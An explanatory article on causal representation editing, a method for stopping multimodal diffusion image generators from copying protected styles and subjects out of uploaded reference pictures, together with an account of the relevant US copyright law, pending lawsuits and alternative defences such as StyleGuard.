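# Blocking unwanted copying of styles and subjects in multimodal diffusion models by editing internal representations

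## How image generators copy from a reference picture

Multimodal diffusion models are image generators whose prompts can contain pictures as well as text. A user can give such a model a photograph of a dog, ask for the dog on a beach, and get a new image with a recognisably similar dog. A user can also supply a single painting and apply the artist's style to any scene they describe, whether or not the artist agreed. One way to block this is representation editing, which changes the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) while it produces an image, but not its weights. *Towards Safe Concept Transfer of Multi-Modal Diffusion via Causal Representation Editing* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) extends the technique to these generators with a method called causal representation editing (CRE).

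In the main example from Dong and colleagues, a user uploads a photograph and a Van Gogh painting and types a prompt of the form "image 1 in the style of image 2". The generator returns the subject of the photograph, repainted with Van Gogh's colours and brushwork. The user doesn't have to train anything or name the painter. Dong and colleagues consider both a plagiarist who sells the results and a customer who never thought about whose painting it was. A style, subject or character that the company running the generator has chosen to block is called a protected concept. A block has to act somewhere between the upload and the finished image, so it helps to know how the generator processes the painting.

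### From noise to image

The generator in this example is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Stable Diffusion is its large-scale implementation. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels and spent much of their computation on detail that people cannot perceive. Rombach and colleagues cite 150 to 1,000 days of GPU time to train the strongest of them, and about five days on one GPU to produce 50,000 samples. A latent diffusion model reduces this computation by working on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns a picture $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. The diffusion runs on this grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. At a downsampling factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes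 a grid of 64 by 64 cells.

To train the model, engineers take the latent of a real picture, pick a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, and mix in Gaussian noise, a little for small $t$ and a great deal for large $t$. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent $z_t$ and the step number and has to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ that went in. Training minimises the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

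A network can separate noise from a picture only if its weights encode a good deal about what pictures look like.

Generation runs the other way. The model starts at $t = T$ with pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes part of that estimate, and repeats the operation on the result while $t$ counts down to 1. If we leave out the constants, one denoising step is

$$z_{t-1} = z_t - \tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, t, p, r)$$

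where $p$ is the text prompt, $r$ is the reference image, and the tilde marks an estimate that the prompt has strengthened, as explained below. After the last step the decoder produces the pixels in a single pass. The number of steps is a setting, commonly between a few dozen and a few hundred. The image takes shape gradually over all of them, so a defence that works inside the generator has many opportunities to intervene, and has to choose among them.

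The network that estimates the noise is a U-Net. Its layers shrink the grid and then enlarge it, and shortcuts between layers of equal size preserve fine detail. Convolution layers combine neighbouring cells, and self-attention layers pass information between distant parts of the picture. The prompt enters through the cross-attention layers, which are its only route into the network in Stable Diffusion's ordinary text-to-image mode.

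### How guidance strengthens the prompt

A standard technique called classifier-free guidance makes the output follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022) proposed it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they delete the prompt from a random share of the examples and put an empty placeholder in its place, so that a single network learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation the model makes both estimates at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

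$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t,t,p,r) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) + s_g\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,p,r) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right)$$

The guidance scale $s_g$ sets how strongly the prompt affects the noise estimate. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the formula gives the plain estimate with the prompt, and above 1 it amplifies the prompt's effect. Dong and colleagues used 7.5 in their transfer experiments, so the change the prompt makes to the estimate is multiplied by 7.5.

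Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)$ times the estimate with the prompt minus $w$ times the estimate without it, so $s_g = 1 + w$ and a scale of 7.5 corresponds to $w = 6.5$. Both conventions are in use, so it is easy to mix them up when comparing papers. A high scale makes the samples less varied. Ho and Salimans presented guidance as a way to trade diversity for the quality of each sample, and a recent textbook, *Generative Models* (2026), describes the same trade-off.

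Because $r$ is inside the bracket with $p$, guidance amplifies the reference image along with the text, and a single scale controls both. An operator who lowers the scale to weaken a copied style also makes the model follow the rest of the user's request less closely.

### Cross-attention

In a cross-attention layer, each cell of the developing image draws information from the prompt. By this point an encoder has turned the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word, or, as described below, a piece of a picture). The layer computes three matrices. The queries $Q$ come from the noisy latent, with one row for each cell. The keys $K$ and the values $V$ come from the prompt, with one row for each token. Each is a linear projection with weights fixed in training:

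$$Q = \ell_Q(z_t), \qquad K = \ell_K(p, r), \qquad V = \ell_V(p, r)$$

The layer compares every query with every key by a dot product, divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores for each cell into positive weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the values:

$$A = \mathrm{Softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

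Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and a cell in the upper left corner of the image matches them with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The layer's output for that cell is 0.7 times the first token's value vector, plus 0.2 times the second's and 0.1 times the third's. The weights determine where in the image a token has influence, and the value vectors determine what it adds there. If some of the tokens come from a Van Gogh painting, the brushwork enters the generated image through their value vectors.

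The weights that belong to one token form a map over the image, which researchers often display to see which region a word controls. *Towards Test-Time Refusals via Concept Negation* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) reports that unwanted concepts are frequently entangled with harmless ones in the same map. The paper describes ProtoRe, an earlier defence from several of the people behind CRE. Because of this entanglement, there may be no token that carries only the protected concept, so deleting a token could remove harmless content too. CRE leaves the tokens unchanged and edits $A$ immediately after the layer computes it.

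### How a picture becomes part of the prompt

Stable Diffusion was built for text prompts, which it encodes with the text half of CLIP. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, trained on 400 million captioned images (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Training pulls the vectors of a picture and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" end up near each other in a shared space. This makes pictures and text comparable, but *MultiFusion* (2023) describes CLIP as unsuited to prompts that mix the two, because it encodes text and images separately and ignores the context around each.

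Early methods trained the generator on each new subject. DreamBooth, for instance, can take several pictures of a particular dog and adjust the model's weights until a made-up word stands for that dog. These methods needed hundreds or thousands of training steps per subject, which somewhat limited casual copying.

*BLIP-Diffusion* (Li, Li and Hoi, 2023) removed most of that effort. Its pipeline starts with a frozen image encoder taken from CLIP. A second network, the Q-Former, takes the image features and a word for the subject, such as "dog", and condenses them into 16 vectors aligned with text. The original Q-Former design produced 32 vectors, but these often overpowered the words of the prompt. The model then attaches the 16 vectors to the user's sentence, roughly as "a dog on a beach, the dog is", followed by the vectors where a description would go. The whole sequence passes through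 CLIP's text encoder, so information from the picture reaches the cross-attention layers in the same way as any word. Dong and colleagues call this scheme "align-after-encoding" because separate encoders handle image and text before the Q-Former brings them together.

The training data for BLIP-Diffusion shows how a model learns which parts of a picture to copy. When Li and colleagues used the same image as input and target, the model tended to reproduce the background or the entire input and ignore the text. They therefore cut the subjects out of about 292,000 photographs, pasted them onto random backgrounds, and trained the model to recover the original photographs. Since the new backgrounds were useless for this task, only the subjects were worth encoding. Without further training, BLIP-Diffusion accepts only one reference image at a time.

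Kosmos-G, the model on which Dong and colleagues built and tested CRE, accepts several reference pictures mixed with text. Pan, Dong and colleagues (2024) present it in *KOSMOS-G* as an attempt to treat images as a "foreign language". A component called the Resampler first reduces the number of vectors per picture, to 64 tokens according to Dong and colleagues. Words and pictures then go as one sequence into a multimodal language model of about 1.6 billion parameters, with markers at the start and end of each picture. Because the language model processes the sequence as a whole, the phrase "in the style of" can affect how it encodes the painting that follows. Dong and colleagues call this "align-before-encoding".

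Stable Diffusion's U-Net cannot use a language model's output directly, so Kosmos-G converts it with a network called AlignerNet. Pan and colleagues trained AlignerNet on captions alone. For each caption, it learned to turn the language model's output into something close to what CLIP's text encoder would have produced. The conversion also worked for pictures, because the language model already placed them in the same space as text. At this stage the system could turn a picture of a cat into an image of some cat. Reproducing the particular cat took another round of training, on about nine million images with captions in which a cut-out of each object followed its name. The U-Net, from Stable Diffusion v1.5, stayed frozen throughout, so the system makes copies with the ordinary weights of a text-to-image model and does not need to change them for a new subject.

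With one picture of a subject in its prompt, Kosmos-G reproduces the subject about as well as DreamBooth, which trains on several pictures of each subject. On DreamBench, a standard test with 30 subjects, Kosmos-G scored 0.694 for how closely its output resembled the subject, and DreamBooth scored 0.668. BLIP-Diffusion without extra training scored 0.594, and real photographs of the same subject score 0.774. Kosmos-G had an advantage because it was given a hand-picked clear photograph of each subject, and it followed the text slightly less well than DreamBooth and BLIP-Diffusion.

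Some concepts are copied more reliably than others. Dong and colleagues tested Kosmos-G without a defence, and a classifier recognised the church from the reference image in 97 per cent of outputs but the cassette player in only 5 per cent. For styles, one of their two classifiers recognised Van Gogh in 44 per cent of outputs and pencil sketch in 19 per cent. They trained the style classifiers themselves, mostly on Kosmos-G's own images, so these rates are best read as a rough ranking. Because the rates vary so much without a defence, a low rate of copying after blocking proves little unless the rate before blocking was also measured.

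*IP-Adapter* (2023) takes another route and gives pictures a cross-attention layer of their own beside each text layer, at a cost of only about 22 million parameters. The two outputs are then added, as *StoryMaker* (2024) sets out:

$$A_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{Attention}(Q, K_{\text{text}}, V_{\text{text}}) + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{Attention}(Q, K_{\text{image}}, V_{\text{image}})$$

Here the picture's contribution is a separate term, which an operator can reduce by lowering $\gamma$. However, this weakens the influence of the whole picture, including any part the user has every right to reuse. Kosmos-G has no such control because text and picture share one set of keys and values.

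These designs were established by 2025, and *MENTOR* (2025) lists BLIP-Diffusion and Kosmos-G among the earlier methods for comparison. Many newer generators are multimodal diffusion transformers, in which text, reference image and output image share the same attention layers, so the account above needs changes to describe them.

### Internal and external risk

Dong and colleagues distinguish two ways a generator can produce something its operator wants to block. In internal risk, the model learned the concept in training, usually from large collections of images scraped from the web, and a text prompt is enough to produce it. This can happen by accident, as in their example of the prompt "Four Horsemen", which may yield nudity the user never asked for. In external risk, the concept comes from a picture the user supplies. Removing the picture and checking whether the text alone still produces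 the result shows which risk is present.

Stable Diffusion can imitate Van Gogh from the name alone, so when Kosmos-G generates a duck in that style, some of the style may come from the uploaded painting and some from what the U-Net already encodes. The example can't separate the two sources. Much the same is true of Disney, Picasso and pencil sketch, the other styles in the CRE experiments. A little-known illustrator whose drawings were never in the training set would be a cleaner test, because no text prompt could retrieve that style by name, while a single uploaded drawing might still be enough to transfer it.

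For the same reason, cleaning the training data does not eliminate external risk. If engineers remove every Van Gogh from the training set and retrain the model, it loses the link between the name and the look. It can still draw contours, choose colours and vary texture, and a style is largely a particular combination of these. A reference image can supply that combination when someone uses the model. Kosmos-G is some evidence that this works, at least for subjects, since its frozen U-Net renders individual pets and toys for which it has no name.

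*Opt-In Art* (2024) comes closer to a direct test for styles. It trained a text-to-image model only on photographs, then taught it an artist's style from a small sample of works. In user studies and on automatic measures, the model performed on a par with leading models trained on large amounts of art. It learned the style through an adapter, a small set of additional weights that needs a short training run on several works, so the experiment does not establish that one picture in a prompt would have the same effect on the same model. The result is still strong evidence that a generator can learn to imitate a painter without having seen paintings beforehand.

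Dong and colleagues raise a similar objection to machine unlearning, which changes a finished model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. They object that unlearning repairs a defect inside the model, whereas the user's picture comes from outside it. Researchers long tested concept erasure (the general name for methods that stop a generator from producing a concept) with text prompts, which measure only the risk that comes from the model itself. The benchmark *M-ErasureBench* (2025) also uses other kinds of input.

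### Where representation editing came from

If an unwanted concept comes from the prompt, one option is to block it by editing the network's activations as the network processes the prompt. The techniques for doing this come mostly from work on language models, although *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) traces the idea to older image generators, in which researchers could make a face smile by shifting the generator's activations in a fixed direction.

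Their own method, activation addition, needs only two short prompts. To push a language model towards affection, they run it on the word "Love" and record the activations $h_+$ at some layer, then run it on "Hate" and record $h_-$. The difference is a steering vector, an activation pattern that stands for a concept. When a user's prompt comes in, they add the vector to the activations $h$ at the same layer, multiplied by a strength $c$:

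$$h \leftarrow h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

With this vector in place, a model given the opening "I hate you because" went on to compliment the reader. A vector for weddings, applied at the best layer, made GPT-2-XL, an older language model, bring up weddings in more than 90 per cent of its outputs, against about 2 per cent without it. The effect was weaker at other layers. When Turner and colleagues steered the model OPT away from toxic language, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of how unnatural the text was rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

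*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more selective method, designed to make language models more truthful. Transformer layers contain many attention heads that work in parallel. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones. Most heads were of little use, but the classifier for the best head was 83 per cent accurate. They then shifted the outputs of the best-scoring heads in the "truthful" direction each time the model produced a token. This raised the truthfulness of the model Alpaca from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent on a benchmark of common misconceptions. Stronger shifts made the answers less helpful, and the researchers left users to find the right strength by trial and error. *SteerVLM* (2025) has since extended activation steering to models that take pictures as input and answer in text.

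CRE edits the output of attention directly, at nearly the same place as inference-time intervention. A diffusion model runs the same layers at every denoising step on an image that keeps changing, so Dong and colleagues define an edit by four choices: the operation, the layers, the positions within a layer, and the steps. Unlike activation addition, which adds a concept, CRE removes one. It derives its steering vector from an example picture, so the operator does not have to describe the style in words.

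## Deciding which styles and subjects to block

An operator who installs CRE must supply a list of protected concepts, with an example picture of each. The law is only a partial guide to what belongs on the list, because many artists who complain about image generators object to the copying of their style, and copyright does not protect a style by itself.

### The harm to artists

The U.S. Copyright Office wrote its multi-part report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* after receiving more than 10,000 public comments in 2023. Part 1, from July 2024, is mainly about digital replicas of people's faces and voices, but it has a short chapter on artistic style. Commenters complained that anyone can ask an image generator for a picture "in the style of" a named artist and get a practically unlimited supply of images that evoke that artist's work. One anonymous artist reported that on 29 November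 2023, the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation of McKernan's style. Several commenters argued that time and labour used to limit how much an imitator could produce.

The commenters have a stake in the outcome, and those the Office quotes describe a threat to income without estimating its size. The McKernan example is more specific, but it is evidence of damage to an artist's public identity, not of lost commissions.

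In Part 3, released as a "pre-publication version" in May 2025, the Office argues that AI output can dilute the market for a whole kind of work. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers are likely to buy fewer human-written ones. The Office adds that imitations of a creator's style may hurt that creator's market even when they don't resemble any particular work. It supports this with comments and examples, not with sales data for visual artists. The most concrete loss it cites is from music, where prosecutors charged a man who had earned more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. Other musicians' royalties shrank because of the fraud, not because the songs imitated their work.

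The best-known case of mass imitation began in March 2025, when users of OpenAI's new image generator produced huge numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. The Office thinks this could undermine the studio's opportunities to license its work, though it gives no estimate of the loss. CRE would not have stopped a user who uploaded only a family photograph and named the style in words, because it checks the uploaded picture for protected concepts and would have found none. Blocking such imitations also requires a defence against internal risk.

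### Styles, works and characters in copyright law

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts from protection, and courts have generally treated style the same way. A federal court in California wrote in *Tangle v. Aritzia* that "style, no matter how creative, is an idea". A court would also struggle to determine how far an artist's claim to a style extended if the claim weren't tied to a particular work.

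The U.S. Copyright Office notes that the output of an "in the style of" request can infringe when it replicates protectible elements of a particular work. Suppose a user uploads an illustrator's painting of a harbour and asks for a duck in the same style. The illustrator probably has no copyright claim if the output shares only the painting's palette and brushwork, but may well have one if it also copies the boats and their arrangement.

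The boundary is not always this clear. In *Whitehead v. CBS/Viacom*, a case about writing, the court said that similar styles can help make two works similar in "total concept and feel", even though copyright doesn't protect style alone. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel goes further, arguing that some of what people call style is sometimes copyrightable.

Characters have a stronger claim to protection. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a developer who trains an image model further on a popular animated series, then uses it to generate the characters. Fair use, the main defence in US copyright law, depends partly on whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. The Office finds it hard to see this use as transformative unless the new images comment on the original or parody it.

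In *CopyJudge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the comparison that courts make between two works. One vision-language model (a model that takes pictures as input and answers in text) breaks both images down into elements such as composition, colour and theme. Another removes the elements that copyright does not cover, such as generic concepts and common motifs. Three models then score the similarity of what remains and revise their scores in light of one another's reasons for up to five rounds, after which a separate model makes the final decision. One test used 10 cartoon characters and 10 artworks. For each of these, the researchers selected and labelled one infringing and one non-infringing image from each of three generators, 120 images in all. Because they labelled the images themselves, this test measures agreement with their judgement, not a court's.

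CopyJudge compares a finished image with one known work. CRE's discriminator, the classifier that checks pictures for protected concepts, sorts them into categories such as "Van Gogh" or "normal". It can't distinguish an output that has copied the boats in the harbour from one that has copied only the brushwork. An operator mainly worried about infringement therefore needs to check the output as well. A reference picture simplifies one part of the legal question. Liu and colleagues point out that infringement requires proof of access to the original, and an upload is good evidence that the user had access.

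Artists also have remedies outside copyright. The Lanham Act, the main US trademark law, prohibits passing off, or presenting goods as someone else's. The Federal Trade Commission told the Copyright Office that mimicking a creator's style may also be unfair competition or a deceptive practice, especially if it misleads buyers or exploits the creator's reputation. Some states let people control the commercial use of their identity, and a few courts have extended this right to a manner of performing. A federal court in Texas recognised a singer's performing style as part of his persona, but a federal court in New York read that state's statute narrowly, excluding style. These remedies depend on facts that a generator doesn't have access to, such as how a user labels and sells a picture.

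In 2024, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that existing law may be enough and recommended against protecting style under a new federal law on digital replicas, though it said it might reconsider if existing remedies prove inadequate. Part 3 of its report gives style some indirect protection. If a company trains a model on an artist's work and the model's imitations of the artist's style damage the artist's market, the Office would count that damage against the company's fair use claim. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, observes that this theory appears in neither controlling case law nor the Copyright Act. Part 3's official standing was also uncertain, because the Office had still not issued a final version two months after the pre-publication one, as HHR Art Law noted in *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases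 Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

Part 3 gives operators a reason to install a block. The Office writes that effective restrictions on a model's output can make its training more transformative, because the system is less able to serve the purpose of the original works. A block that fails when someone uploads a picture would support that argument less strongly.

### The lawsuits over generated images

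Artists filed *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the first copyright class action against image-generation companies, in January 2023. A ruling on the companies' motions to dismiss narrowed the case only slightly (JD Supra, *Andersen v. Stability AI*). The artists still have copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and Lanham Act claims against Midjourney. On 28 September 2026, Judge William Orrick scheduled the hearing on class certification and summary judgment for 29 September 2027. There is no trial date (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026).

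The film studios' case against Midjourney is more directly about outputs. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed a few months later. According to Yang's *Framing the Future*, the core allegation is that Midjourney copied and distributed the studios' characters. These include Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, according to Dmytro Syzov's *Midjourney* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Syzov also reports that the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, said they do not want to shut Midjourney down and only want it to stop copying their films and programmes. In effect, the studios are demanding that Midjourney block particular subjects.

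The studios accuse Midjourney of infringing directly and of contributing to infringement by others. In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to throw out the contributory claim, relying on the Supreme Court's decision that year in *Cox v. Sony* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). *Cox* limited internet providers' liability for their customers' copying. Midjourney argues that there is no evidence that it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). The motion was still pending on 29 September 2026, when a magistrate judge settled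 how Midjourney must hand over its training data (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026).

The claim of contributory infringement matters for reference pictures because the user both supplies the protected work and asks for the copy. If Midjourney wins the motion, operators will face less legal risk from what their users upload, although the studios' claim of direct infringement will remain. If the studios win, a service that advertises its ability to copy characters will be in a weak legal position.

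In a newer case about the line between style and work, EVOX Productions sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face over about 104,000 licensed car photographs. In October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing among other things that the outputs copy only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). If the court accepts this argument, it will be harder to claim that copyright law requires operators to block styles, though they could still block them as a matter of policy.

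### What image services refuse

Some services already go further than copyright requires. OpenAI stated on its website in July 2024 that it had designed DALL·E 3 to decline requests for an image in the style of a living artist. Microsoft's Copilot at the time let living artists, celebrities and organisations ask for limits on images associated with their names and brands. The U.S. Copyright Office cites both policies. OpenAI's rule covers artists who have never heard of it, but it also covers artists who don't mind being imitated. Microsoft's limits apply only to those who ask for them.

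OpenAI's rule does not cover dead artists. In *Unpacking the US Copyright Office's Third Report on Generative AI*, Groothaert (2025) describes asking DALL·E 3 for a view of the sea in the style of Van Gogh and getting a picture that plainly resembled *The Starry Night*. A studio's house style is a harder case because the studio is not itself a living artist but may employ several.

These policies also don't establish how often requests are actually refused, and both depend largely on names. A filter that searches prompts for artists' names will miss a request to paint one uploaded picture "in the style of image 2". To apply the same policy to reference pictures, an operator has to recognise the style in the picture itself.

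### The case against blocking a style

Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, both told the Copyright Office that later artists should remain free to build on existing styles. Google warned that a law protecting style would impoverish the "cultural commons", and the Foundation objected that style is too elusive to be a basis for limiting speech. Artists learn by imitation, and schools of painting exist because painters share techniques. If nobody can legally own a style, a company that blocks one gives the artist control that the law has deliberately withheld.

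The usual reply is that machines have changed the scale of imitation. In Part 3, the U.S. Copyright Office rejects the argument that training a model is inherently transformative because it resembles human learning. It notes that people retain imperfect impressions of what they have seen, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that creates at superhuman speed. This reasoning is about copying works to train a model, and it does not establish that a user who wants one picture in a borrowed style is doing something wrong.

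A block can also stop plainly lawful work. Someone might upload a painting to parody it, or because they have a licence or painted it themselves. CRE's discriminator uses only the picture, so an illustrator who uploads her own drawing to try out a new scene would trigger the block she asked for. An operator could exempt her account, but this is not part of the method.

These objections are weaker against blocking one living artist's style at that artist's request than against blocking a genre or a medium. The narrow block affects fewer users and protects an artist whose customers might otherwise use imitations. It also applies to only one service, so people can still paint in that style by hand or with other tools. The objections become stronger if the few largest services all adopt the same blocklist, because for many users it would then have much the same effect as a law.

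### CRE's threat model

In security research, a threat model describes who might misuse a system and what the defender knows and can do. Dong and colleagues' threat model includes a "regulator" who defines the protected concepts and fully controls the model while it generates images. The regulator could be a public body, but the operator of the service has to carry out the controls. Users can send prompts and receive images through an API, but they can't access the model itself. The defender knows nothing in advance about the prompts they will send.

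The reference image $r$ may contain any of $K$ listed concepts, $\tilde{c}_1, \ldots, \tilde{c}_K$, and the defender must keep them out of the generated image $I$. Each kind of concept needs at least one example image, which suits an illustrator whose style has no common name.

The threat model depends on users reaching the generator only through an API, because CRE runs as extra code beside unchanged weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can delete that code and restore the original generator. The threat model therefore suits a commercial service but not the release of open weights.

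Dong and colleagues let regulators draw up the list from existing laws, regulations or proposals by copyright owners, but do not describe how to check a proposal. A company could claim a style it does not own, or an artist could submit an example picture that is mostly typical of a whole genre. One possible procedure is the one the Copyright Office recommends for digital replicas, under which online services escape liability if they remove a replica promptly after learning of it or receiving a sufficiently reliable notice. The Office has also warned that parts of the existing notice system for copyright do not work as Congress intended. A list of blocked styles would need at least as much care, because each entry affects every future request that matches it, while a takedown notice removes particular files.

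CRE lets an operator change the list of blocked concepts without retraining the generator. Dong and colleagues expect the list to change for legal and copyright reasons, which seems right while the main lawsuits are still open. To add a concept, the operator has to train a discriminator for it and find the denoising steps at which editing works best, but removing one only requires switching off its edit.

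### An artist who permits the hat but not the style

In the conference slides for the CRE paper, Dong and colleagues imagine an artist who gives the service instructions for three pictures. The service may copy the background of the first picture but not the church in it, a hat from the second but not the style, and neither the object nor the style from the third. A simple refusal would comply with all the prohibitions but would also prevent the uses the artist allowed.

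The second instruction nearly reverses the default position in copyright, because the artist allows copying of the hat but forbids copying of her style. A distinctively drawn hat may contain protected expression, but a style as such does not. The instruction makes sense as a licence term or a service's own policy, but an operator could not derive it from copyright law alone.

The artist's instructions also don't match CRE's list exactly, because they apply to elements of individual pictures, while CRE's entries apply to concepts wherever they appear. An operator could list her style but not the hat, and CRE would then try to remove the style from any request that uses any of her pictures. However, an entry for "church" would block churches in other people's pictures too, unless the operator trained the discriminator to recognise that particular church. To follow the artist's wishes exactly,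 the service would need to recognise the individual picture and look up its permissions, a step Dong and colleagues do not describe.

### Effectiveness and precision

Dong and colleagues say any defence of this kind must be effective, keeping the protected concept out of the output, and precise, preserving the rest of the picture. They add that users who request nothing on the list should notice no difference.

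Removing a style completely conflicts with preserving the rest of the image. A service that returned a blank image whenever it recognised a Van Gogh would block the style but be useless to the artist who permits the hat. A very light edit would keep the hat but leave visible brushstrokes. Dong and colleagues show sample images in which CRE removes a Van Gogh or pencil-sketch style while keeping hats and buildings. These few selected images show that CRE can do both, but not how often it succeeds. Precision also depends on the discriminator, since a false alarm triggers an unnecessary edit.

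The paper describes effectiveness as ensuring the "legality" of the generated image, which claims too much. Removing a style doesn't make an image lawful if it still reproduces a protected composition, and the image may have been lawful with the style. CRE can measure only whether a listed concept is present, and the legal value of removing that concept depends on how well the operator chose the list.

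### The four test styles

The CRE experiments use four styles: Van Gogh, Picasso, Disney and pencil sketch. Dong and colleagues call all of them unsafe concepts, but an operator would have different reasons for blocking each one.

| Test style | What the label refers to | Position in copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | A painter who died in 1890 | The style is free, and the paintings are out of copyright |
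| Picasso | A painter who died in 1973 | The style is free, but many of the works are still in copyright |
| Disney | The house style of a company with many artists | The style is free, but many of the characters are in copyright |
| Pencil sketch | A medium | Nobody owns it, though individual drawings may be in copyright |

Van Gogh's style is a convenient test because almost anyone can recognise it. He is a poor choice for a real block, since he has no market left to protect and museums and teachers have good reasons to use his work. There is more at stake with Picasso, whose works remain protected until the end of 2043 in countries where copyright lasts for 70 years after the artist's death. However, he changed his style several times, so a single example picture can represent only one of his periods.

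Disney is the closest of the four to a live dispute, but the company is suing Midjourney over characters, while the experiment measures a style. A new princess drawn in Disney's style raises a different legal question from a copy of an existing one. Dong and colleagues show sample images in which CRE removes Mickey Mouse and R2D2, and such characters are much better candidates for a list. An entry for a character still has to be specific, because the earliest version of Mickey Mouse came out of US copyright in 2024.

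A block on pencil sketches would be hard to justify because it would affect every student and designer who uploads a rough drawing, and it would protect no one in particular. The ten objects in the other main experiment, which include churches, golf balls and a breed of dog, are also too general for anyone to own. Dong and colleagues chose them from earlier work because they are easy to recognise. These concepts are reasonable for testing whether an edit removes what it should, but they are a poor guide to what an operator should block.

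In their experiments, Dong and colleagues represent each style with a single reference picture, partly to simulate real conditions. This is realistic for an artist who submits one work with a request for protection. But a picture also has a subject and a composition, and one picture is not enough to tell which of its features recur in the artist's other work.

None of the four styles (Van Gogh, Picasso, Disney and pencil sketch) is that of a living artist, although OpenAI's policy refers specifically to living artists and they made many of the complaints to the Copyright Office. The four styles look very different from one another, so a classifier can separate them easily. A contemporary illustrator, however, may have dozens of colleagues with a similar palette and line, some of whom learned from the same teachers or influenced one another. An operator who wants to protect one illustrator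 without blocking her colleagues would have to test the block on their pictures too.

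## Choosing among the available defences

Developers can try to block a style by removing an artist's work from the training data or by changing the model's weights after training. Artists can alter their pictures before publishing them, and whoever runs the generator can steer it, edit its activations or check the finished image. Some of these defences do little against a style supplied in a reference picture, and some stop working once someone else has a copy of the model.

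### Filtering the training data

The earliest defence is for the developer to leave protected work out of the training set. According to *SteerDiff* (2024), this requires retraining the model, and removing whole classes of pictures often lowers image quality. Excluding work this way also comes too late for artists whose work was used to train a model that has already been released, and a user can still supply the missing style with a reference picture.

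Filtering doesn't always work for text prompts either. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) examined Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content from the diffusion model's training data but not from the text encoder's. The model still produced unwanted nudity, and did so more often than the unfiltered version 1.4 with a run-time defence. Filtering and the run-time defence worked best together. Even so, Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all unwanted material from the training data, because their defence uses what the model has learned about a concept to suppress it.

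### Perturbing artworks before publication

Artists can act without anyone's cooperation by slightly changing a picture's pixels before posting it. Glaze, a tool from 2023, searches for a change that is hard to see but moves the picture's features, as an image encoder computes them, towards those of a picture in another style. If someone later fine-tunes a generator (trains it further on a small set of pictures) using the altered ones, the generator should learn the wrong style.

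Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StyleGuard*, base their version on earlier findings that the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma$ of an image's features contain much of its style. They adjust the protected picture $p$ to minimise

$$\lVert\mu_p-\mu_t\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma_p-\sigma_t\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_p-\mu_c\rVert^2-\lVert\sigma_p-\sigma_c\rVert^2$$

where $t$ is a target picture in a different style and $c$ is the clean original. The first two terms pull the picture towards the target style and the last two push it away from its own. Two further terms make the picture harder for a diffusion model to learn from and the perturbation harder to remove. No pixel value changes by more than 8 out of 255.

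Li and colleagues tested StyleGuard on 40 artists from the WikiArt collection. Their precision score measures the share of imitations that fall within the range of those from a model trained on clean paintings. The score was 0.60 without protection, 0.15 with Glaze and 0.00 with StyleGuard. After several kinds of image processing, Glaze's score rose to between 0.30 and 0.60, while StyleGuard's stayed at or below 0.05. StyleGuard takes about 20 minutes per picture on eight graphics cards, so protecting 500 pictures would take an illustrator about a week. Li and colleagues also found it less effective against commercial image tools and one common form of fine-tuning.

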